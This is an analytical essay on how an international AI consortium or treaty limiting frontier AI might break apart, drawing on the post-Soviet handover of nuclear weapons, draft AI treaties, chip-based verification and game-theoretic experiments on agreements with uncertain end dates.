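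Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, claimed that his country was a "temporary" nuclear state. The NPT counts a country as a nuclear power if it tested a bomb before 1967, and the Soviet Union had been testing in Kazakhstan since 1949. Baker told him the NPT had no category for temporary nuclear states. Nazarbayev also wanted an American promise of immediate help if anyone attacked Kazakhstan. He gave way in May 1992, when he had just signed a defence treaty with Russia and was in Washington partly to sign an oil deal with Chevron. Even then, Kazakhstan put off joining the NPT until December 1993, because it wanted any concession that Ukraine might win by holding out.

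Ukraine held out longest. Its parliament postponed the Lisbon package, and many politicians argued that the country owned the weapons and should be paid for them. A deal with the United States and Russia in January 1994 offered Ukraine economic support. In Budapest that December, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it.

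Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Britain and the United States sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but the Budapest document did not oblige them to fight. A common view, reflected in the title of a timeline by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, is that Ukraine gave up its arsenal for peace and got Russia's war instead.

It is much less clear whether keeping the weapons would have prevented the war. Ukraine had a missile factory but lacked other essential parts of a weapons programme, and Budjeryn argues that its claims of ownership were not an attempt to keep a working deterrent. The warheads were also ageing. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian defence-industry official, wrote in 1994 that they had a permitted life of 12 years and that some of those in Ukraine were close to it. He suggested that Russia stop asking for them, since Ukraine would soon be asking Russia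 to take them away and would have to pay. Kataev had an interest in saying so, but Ukraine would have needed to build much new industry to replace the warheads.

The war has still made it harder to persuade states to accept such assurances. If an AI consortium broke up and the larger powers asked a smaller member to hand over its chips in return for a promise to respect its sovereignty, that member would probably want an alliance instead.

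### Money, uranium and unpaid scientists

On 12 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that provided $400 million a year to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. People usually call the programme Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators behind it. Three days later the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said on television that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their 25,000 to 30,000 weapons, they could lose as many as 250.

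The National Security Archive gives Nunn-Lugar much of the credit for the fact that none did, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued that the programme had done relatively little. The critics have a point about the tactical weapons. The army had already brought them home by June 1992, when, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Bush and Yeltsin signed the agreement that let the programme operate in Russia. American money mattered more for later work, including the destruction of missiles and silos in Ukraine.

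The United States also paid to get dangerous material out of reach. In Project Sapphire in 1994, an American team secretly flew about 500 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a metal plant in Kazakhstan. If all of it was weapons-grade, it was enough for about 18 bombs by the measure inspectors use. In a much larger deal, the United States agreed in 1993 to buy about 500 tonnes of uranium from Soviet warheads, diluted into fuel for power stations. The price was some $17 billion over 20 years, which meant Russia could earn money from each warhead it took apart.

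The worst security problems were in Russia, the country that had kept control of the arsenal. Some guards went unpaid for months and left their posts, and power cuts switched off alarms and cameras. The Soviet Union had protected nuclear material mainly by isolating the people who worked with it and having the secret police watch everyone, so its sites had few of the physical safeguards that American ones did. The isolation and surveillance weakened along with the state. Police in several countries recovered small amounts of stolen uranium and plutonium during the 1990s, but no warheads.

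Weapons scientists were another worry. In July 1993 the staff of Russia's two main weapons laboratories had not received that month's salaries, and two years later a member of parliament warned that nuclear specialists were "driven to desperation". The International Science and Technology Center, which foreign governments helped set up in 1994, gave them paid civilian research. A 1992 American law also offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons or other high technology.

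### Why the weapons did not spread

Russia could take charge of the arsenal immediately because the command system already ran through Moscow. The United States, the only country powerful enough to back a rival claim, wanted Russia to have the weapons. The new states needed recognition, trade and investment more than missiles they could not launch. Ukraine and Belarus had declared in 1990 that they intended to be free of nuclear weapons, partly because of the Chernobyl disaster. Budjeryn also thinks the NPT mattered, because it had settled long before 1991 who could legitimately own such weapons.

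The warheads could also be counted. In September 1991 the CIA listed 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia and the location of each. Every warhead that a train carried from Ukraine to Russia left Ukraine with one fewer.

An AI consortium would have none of this in place. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States would come closest to Russia's position, with 52% of the equity and half of the data centres. But the consortium might well have collapsed because the other members no longer trusted the United States, and they would then be unlikely to accept it as the sole successor. No treaty defines which countries may have frontier AI. If China had stayed outside the consortium, it would have little reason to help the United States collect what was left.

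### What a consortium would leave behind

Model weights would be the hardest thing to recover. A purchase like the American uranium deal could not take them off the market, because the seller might have kept a copy. A split encryption key would be the closest equivalent to Moscow's launch codes, but it would do little to protect weights that were in use on the day of the collapse. Time would not solve the problem as it did for Ukraine's warheads, because old weights keep working even as they become less competitive.

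The consortium's staff would disperse, and they would have better job offers than the Soviet scientists had. A modest salary could keep a physicist in Moscow from selling secrets abroad when the alternative was no salary, but national programmes and rich companies would compete to hire a former consortium engineer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Paying 5,000 people a million dollars a year to stay out of frontier work would cost $5 billion annually, more than twelve times the Nunn-Lugar budget before adjusting for inflation. Governments could find the money, but they would be paying people to refuse jobs that the same governments were offering.

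Chips are the part of the consortium that most resembles the Soviet missiles. They can be counted, and large data centres are hard to hide or move. Like Ukraine in 1992, a host country would hold equipment that others wanted back. But an ordinary chip, unlike a Soviet missile, needs no code from another capital, so the host could load its own software and start training.

An AI collapse could also move quickly. The last Soviet strategic warheads took almost five years to reach Russia, and little happened in the meantime because the states holding them could not use them. By the October 2025 chip count, a training run of 10^27 operations would take weeks on American chips and months on Chinese ones. If negotiations took as long as those over the Lisbon Protocol, governments would have trained their models before the talks ended.

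### A ban with an expensive exit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to stop superintelligence for as long as the danger lasts, possibly decades. This is close to the indefinite halt that *AI 2040* calls Plan S. The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first two members of an executive council. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require inspectors from both countries to approve those between 10^22 and 10^24.

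The draft prepares for a break mainly by controlling chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored site. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing AI services. Bringing the chips together is partly meant to make them easier to disable if a member breaks out. The council could also cap the number of chips made each year, to stop any country from stockpiling them and then leaving. Even sales of chip-making machines between members would need the whole council's consent, because a country might join, build an industry with imported machines, and withdraw.

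Countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring, though members could stop that too. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined.

The agreement has no end date. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition common in arms treaties. The consequences are much harsher than in those treaties, because during the 12 months the departing country would have to send all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places the council approved, or destroy them under supervision. At the draft's price per chip, the American chips in the October 2025 count alone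 would have cost about $34 billion.

These terms would work if a small country left a coalition of everyone else, but they would work badly if the United States or China left. The council acts by consensus, and nothing in the draft takes away a departing member's seat, so that member could veto every proposed destination for its own chips. The other power could attack the data centres without the council's permission, but it would be attacking a nuclear-armed state.

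A government planning to race would also be unlikely to give notice, because it would have to surrender its chips before it was free to use them. It would do better to break out without warning. Japan announced its departure from the naval treaty two years ahead because it could keep its shipyards. Scher and colleagues expect withdrawal to be difficult to control, and cite North Korea, which left the NPT and built a bomb despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as kill switches in each other's clusters, chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, and data centres within a rival's reach.

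They also considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild before it could train a dangerous model. They decided against this because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors could monitor the chips well enough. Keeping the chips and factories makes the breakout time much shorter if the agreement fails.

Even so, a collapsed ban would leave less behind than a collapsed monopoly. Under a ban that worked, the newest large models would date from before the agreement, and no team would have recent experience of building better ones. An exclusive project would have kept producing both newer models and the expertise to build them, and its members would then fight over these. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running, because after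 that inspectors would have to control every use of the model as well as new training.

### How much the first defector gains

Whether a breakup happens depends partly on what a government expects to gain by moving first. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose building a secure processor into AI chips. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip had been doing, or block it from doing forbidden work. They use a simple model to work out which kind of agreement would then be stable.

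Two powers have an agreement that is worth 1 to each. If either breaks it, both race. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first defector wins if it does not. The expected value of defecting first is *W*(1 − *p*)*q*, so a government does better to stay if

*q* < 1/[*W*(1 − *p*)]

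| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Stay if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for *W* and 10% a reasonable level of danger. A government would then need almost three-to-one odds of winning for defection to be worthwhile. They add that if the danger exceeds 1/*W*, no advantage would be enough to tempt a government to defect. But their inequality puts that threshold at 1 − 1/*W*, which is one third instead of two thirds when *W* is 1.5. The agreement is therefore more stable on this point than they claim.

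The model also favors cooperation by treating defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Most governments would consider defeat less bad than that, which would make racing more attractive. The model also has only two players and assumes that the agreement ends because one of them cheats. The Soviet Union collapsed for reasons other than a republic's desire for nuclear weapons. An AI consortium could likewise fail over money or a political crisis in a leading member, even if its designers had balanced the incentives well.

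By this test, the best agreement is the one that raises the first defector's chance of winning the least. Aarne and Petrie conclude that chips that only report on their work would probably do better than chips that enforce rules, because the rival can respond as soon as it sees a breach, which keeps *q* near 50%.

An exclusive project does badly on the same test because it has the only frontier programme, which leaves its members with nothing comparable to respond with. Suppose the host of the main data centres thought seizing them would give it a 90% chance of winning. With *W* at 1.5, it would hold back only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 26%. The kill switches and split weights in MacAskill's draft are meant to lower the host's chance of winning.

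But the design that best discourages a breakup also makes one more dangerous, because when an agreement based on reporting fails, nothing stops any country from using its overhang of chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this, and note that the added danger might deter defection. They would prefer enforced rules if a country could win decisively before others could respond, perhaps within hours, but in April 2025 they did not find such a fast win plausible. It would be more plausible late in a long agreement, when accumulated chips could make an intelligence explosion very fast.

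Rules enforced by chips would also outlast the institution that made them. In Aarne and Petrie's version, chips accept new rules only if all of a small group of major powers sign them. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, and a chip with expired rules locks. If the powers stopped speaking to each other, AI chips everywhere could shut down, including those running hospitals' software. The shutdown would stop a race and give every government an urgent reason to talk. It would also give enormous power to any country that had secretly unlocked its own chips, since it could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the powers extend the old rules without the others, or letting chips with expired rules keep doing small jobs.

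## Uncertain and condition-triggered end dates

Backward induction needs a last round that every player can identify in advance, which the Soviet Union lacked because nobody had planned the date of its breakup. Leaving the end date of an exclusive project uncertain might therefore help to protect it. Its members could renew it for a few years at a time, or agree to end it once experts judge more powerful AI to be safe. How well this works depends on the end hazard, the chance that the project ends in the next period given that it has lasted until now.

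### Why a random end can sustain cooperation

Suppose that after every round the agreement survives with probability *δ*, and that each country complies until the other breaks out and then races for good. A country that complies expects C in this round and in every later one, worth C/(1 − *δ*) in total. A country that breaks out gets T once and R from then on, worth T + *δ*R/(1 − *δ*). Complying is at least as good if

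*δ* ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

Payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 put this threshold at one half. Cooperation can therefore be rational in an agreement with a 50% chance of surviving each round, even though such an agreement lasts only two rounds on average. If the game were known to last exactly two rounds, both countries would defect in the first. With a random end, no round is certain to be the last, so a country that defects always gives up some expected benefit from future cooperation.

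The margin is much smaller if a breakout is worth more. If breaking out alone is worth 21 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 18/20, or 0.9, and a chance of ending above 10% per round breaks cooperation. A round is the time a rival needs to notice a breakout and respond. An agreement with a 10% chance of ending each year has less than a 1% chance of ending in any month, so inspectors who exposed breakouts within a month instead of a year would make a random end date much safer.

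The threshold also applies only if each country trusts the other to comply at first. If A thinks B is as likely to break out from the start as to comply, *δ* must be at least (T − C + R − S)/(T − S) for A to comply, which is 0.6 for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### Experiments with random and fixed ends

People might cooperate more in a game with a random end only because they expect it to be long. To test this, Pedro Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was zero, one half or three quarters, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. The table shows how many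 students cooperated in the first round of a game after they had played three games of the same kind.

| Length of game | Random end | Fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9% | 10% |
| 2 rounds (on average or exactly) | 31% | 13% |
| 4 rounds (on average or exactly) | 46% | 35% |

In round four of the longest games, 35% of students cooperated if the end was random, but only 11% if they knew it was the last round. Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. In theory, cooperation was possible only if the chance of continuing was above a threshold, which was 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. When the chance was one half, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. Students evidently responded to the threshold, but most pairs failed to cooperate even when theory allowed it.

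Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found a smaller difference. They had 80 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, play one long game each. Some pairs knew that the game would end after round 22, and some knew only that it would last at least 22 rounds. For the rest, the game had either a one-in-six or a five-in-six chance of continuing after round 22.

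Over the first 22 rounds, cooperation averaged 42% with the known end, 51% with the unknown end, and 60% and 61% with the two random ends. With only ten pairs in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant. In theory, these payoffs support cooperation only when the chance of continuing is above a threshold of 0.31, yet students cooperated at almost the same rate whether that chance was five in six or one in six. Cooperation dropped clearly only in the group with the known end, in the last three rounds.

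Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, do not consider this result very informative, because students who played only once could not learn from experience. They pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers and estimated how much cooperation would rise if the chance of another round went from about 10% to about 90%. For one typical set of payoffs, first-round cooperation would rise by 14 percentage points in people's first game, 39 points in their seventh and 61 in their fifteenth.

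The smaller effect is the relevant one for an AI agreement, because governments would be playing their first game. Their advisers could explain the theory to them, but the experiments give little reason to expect that an uncertain end would greatly increase cooperation on its own. Judging by the London students, it might prevent the late drop in cooperation that occurs when players know which rounds are the last.

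### A little doubt about the date

The end date need not be random for cooperation to survive, because backward induction can fail when the number of rounds is not common knowledge. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proved that a very small gap in that knowledge is enough to allow cooperation. In his model, the players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin and almost always know it exactly. Each also knows that the other knows it, and so on for a large but finite number of steps.

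*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) studied a similar uncertainty in the laboratory. One player saw the true number of rounds, and the other saw a number that was five too low. A player who saw 10 could work out that the game would last either 10 or 15 rounds. In theory, such players might either defect throughout or cooperate until the second-last round, and many kept cooperating.

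The date in a treaty is public, but governments may still have private information about when the monopoly will end. A government may know that it will refuse to renew an agreement, or when its own data centres will be ready, without knowing the same about its rivals. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) shows that partners who each privately know a deadline for their partnership can keep cooperating, even if their deadlines are strongly correlated. It doesn't show that governments would choose to do so.

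An uncertain end date also spreads preparation over the whole life of an agreement. Suppose that a government's chips stay competitive for three years. If the monopoly is due to end in eight years, buying chips now for a national programme makes no sense. If the monopoly instead has a 10% chance of ending each year, chips bought in any year of the monopoly have a 27% chance of still being competitive when it ends. A cautious government might therefore always keep some chips ready, though it would have less reason to build rapidly near the end.

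### Conditions that members can see coming

If the monopoly ends when a condition is met, such as the arrival of AGI or success in a safety test, its end date is uncertain at first. But governments can watch progress towards the condition, and as it gets closer to being met, the monopoly becomes more likely to end soon.

Suppose the hazard is 5% in the first year, 10% in the second, 20% in the third, 40% in the fourth, 60% in the fifth and 80% in every later year. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is 50%. The hazard rises above that limit in the fifth year and stays there, so both countries break out that year. In the fourth year the hazard is below the limit, but each country expects a race in the fifth year whatever it does now, so it gains nothing by holding back. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year. If both governments can foresee the whole path, cooperation therefore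 fails in the first year, even though the agreement has a 95% chance of surviving that year.

*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which cooperation can unravel even though there is no last possible round. The chance of continuing starts close to 1 and falls towards one half, but never reaches it. Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get nothing. If a lone defector gets 4, the chance of continuing must be at least one half to sustain cooperation. It always stays above that, and cooperation can last if the fall is slow enough. If a lone defector gets 5, the threshold rises to 0.6. The chance of continuing eventually drops below this, so rational players defect from the first round, however slow the fall.

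Bernheim and Dasgupta reach a more hopeful result for games in which the chance of continuing falls towards zero. Players who can only cooperate or defect will still defect from the start. Players who can choose any degree of cooperation may sustain some of it, because a player who shows a little restraint gives up almost nothing and the other gains more than that. The chance of continuing must not fall too fast, but halving every round is slow enough. This favours an agreement that relaxes its limits in many small steps, so that members never have to choose between full restraint and an open race.

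Members can also try to bring the condition about or prevent it. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the five-year limit starts when AGI is developed, so a founder ready to race would want the expert committee to rule early that AGI exists, while one that was behind would want it to wait. The Iran deal reduced this problem by letting an early favourable report from inspectors lift the arms and missile limits but not the enrichment limits.

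Finke expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting the condition for ending the limits, whether or not that makes AI safer. If the limits were to end after a long period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident. If they were to end once certain countries had joined a global AI project, any of those countries could keep them in force by not joining.

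Vague conditions can lead to a different kind of dispute. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement, quoted by Scher and colleagues, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and strong public support for it. A government that disliked the judgment on whether these conditions had been met could find scientists who disagreed, or campaign to change public opinion.

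Tests are more definite conditions, but passing one may be weak evidence of safety. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, during which no one got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have lifted its limits too soon.

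### Finke's five-year proposal

Finke's July 2026 paper compares possible conditions one by one. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used to train an AI model, and that they cannot shut down each other's data centres. Meeting a condition would normally raise the cap by a step, and a large enough increase would in effect end the agreement. Finke surveyed earlier arms and environmental agreements and found none that specified how to tell when the agreement had served its purpose and could end. Their exit clauses mostly deal with members that want to leave before then.

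Finke judges each condition by four criteria. In order of importance, they are accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when people try to manipulate it), sovereignty (whether a government that changes its mind can withdraw), verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met) and precedent. The table gives his ratings.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
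|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members specify the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

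Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to define how much is enough. A panel of experts could decide, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the panel's view. A fixed date, by contrast, is easy to verify but has no connection to the danger. Finke adds that it would give developers time to prepare and give everyone who wanted to influence the renewal a common moment to act.

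He recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the cap. The conditions for relaxing it would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

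This gives governments time to learn what a good condition would be, but it also tells everyone when the agreement may end. Whether members comply in the fifth year would depend on how likely renewal was and how long a renewed agreement would last. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a country that breaks out alone gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in each later year, so if renewal would bring ten more years on average, a 10% chance of it is enough to deter a breakout. If breaking out alone scores 21 instead of 5, the immediate gain is 18 points and the chance of renewal must be at least 90%. A final two-year extension would help little, because both countries would know which round was the last.

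The extension also seems to need every member's consent, so a member that wanted to race could refuse. Finke suggests that approval from an agreed group of members might be enough to move to the next phase. No single member could then block the move, but some governments would be bound by terms they had rejected.

The four months' notice is meant for a case in which a country outside the agreement has bought the chips for a frontier training run and is starting to build a data centre. Members would have about as long to respond as the fastest such construction has taken. Almost three quarters of the agreements in a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites had longer notice periods. Four months' notice would give little protection against a member that already had its data centres running.

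If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a strange precedent, since it let any member end it with two years' notice, and Japan did. A government with no legal way out might also refuse to join, or might defect in secret instead of leaving openly.

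### Renewal, notice and inspection

Governments could instead write the agreement so that it continues unless they act to end it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came close to this. It required its members to hold a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Letting it lapse was not an option, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

Renewal by default mainly reduces the risk of collapse, because the agreement no longer lapses if governments are too deadlocked or distracted to renew it, as nearly happened with New START in 2021. It also makes a late covert breakout less attractive, since no year is certain to be the last. It does less to stop members from preparing for the agreement's end, because they may still suspect that one of them will leave. As the Intelsat negotiations showed, a member that likes the existing terms can also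 keep them by negotiating slowly.

Long notice periods for withdrawal also help mainly to prevent collapse. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and did not return, so the notice period had delayed its exit by ten years. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, requires 12 months' notice, and a state at war remains bound until the war is over. A similar clause in an AI agreement would stop governments from leaving legally when they most feared each other.

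A notice period has the drawback of turning an uncertain end date into a known one. Every member would start preparing on the day one of them gave notice, and backward induction would apply to the remaining months. A secret programme would also need to stay hidden only until the notice ran out. But very short notice favours whoever has prepared most. A reasonable length might be the time the slowest major member would need to start its own programme, so that it did not have to begin early for fear of being left behind.

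Continuing inspections after the sunset is the most direct remedy for a late covert breakout. A government that starts a forbidden training run three months before the sunset is counting on nobody finding it in that time. If inspectors kept their access for another two or three years, they could compare the government's first legal models with its records of chip use, and might find that some of the training took place before the sunset. Under the Iran deal, inspectors would have kept monitoring centrifuge parts for five years after the last limits on enrichment ended. Continued inspection might also slightly reduce anticipatory preparation, because a government that can see its rivals' programmes after the sunset has less need to prepare for a surprise.

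A late discovery would deter cheating only if the cheater still had something to lose. Benoît and Krishna describe an arrangement in which two players each pay into a joint account at the start of the game and share the money at the end. If they can't agree how to divide it, neither gets anything. In their example, the account has grown to 8 points with interest by the end. Two players who have cooperated throughout take 4 each, but if one has defected, the other takes all 8. Defecting in the last round gains only 3 points, which is less than the 4 the defector would lose.

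This punishment makes the innocent player richer, so that player has no reason to forgive the defector. It would have one if punishing meant open hostility. The defector could still reject the division and leave both with nothing, so governments would need an arbitrator to release the money after the final inspections. The deposits would also have to be large. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each country would have to risk losing more than 2 points. If a breakout were worth 21, each would have to risk more than 18, which is nine years' worth of the difference between complying and racing. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI might well decide it could afford to lose the deposit.
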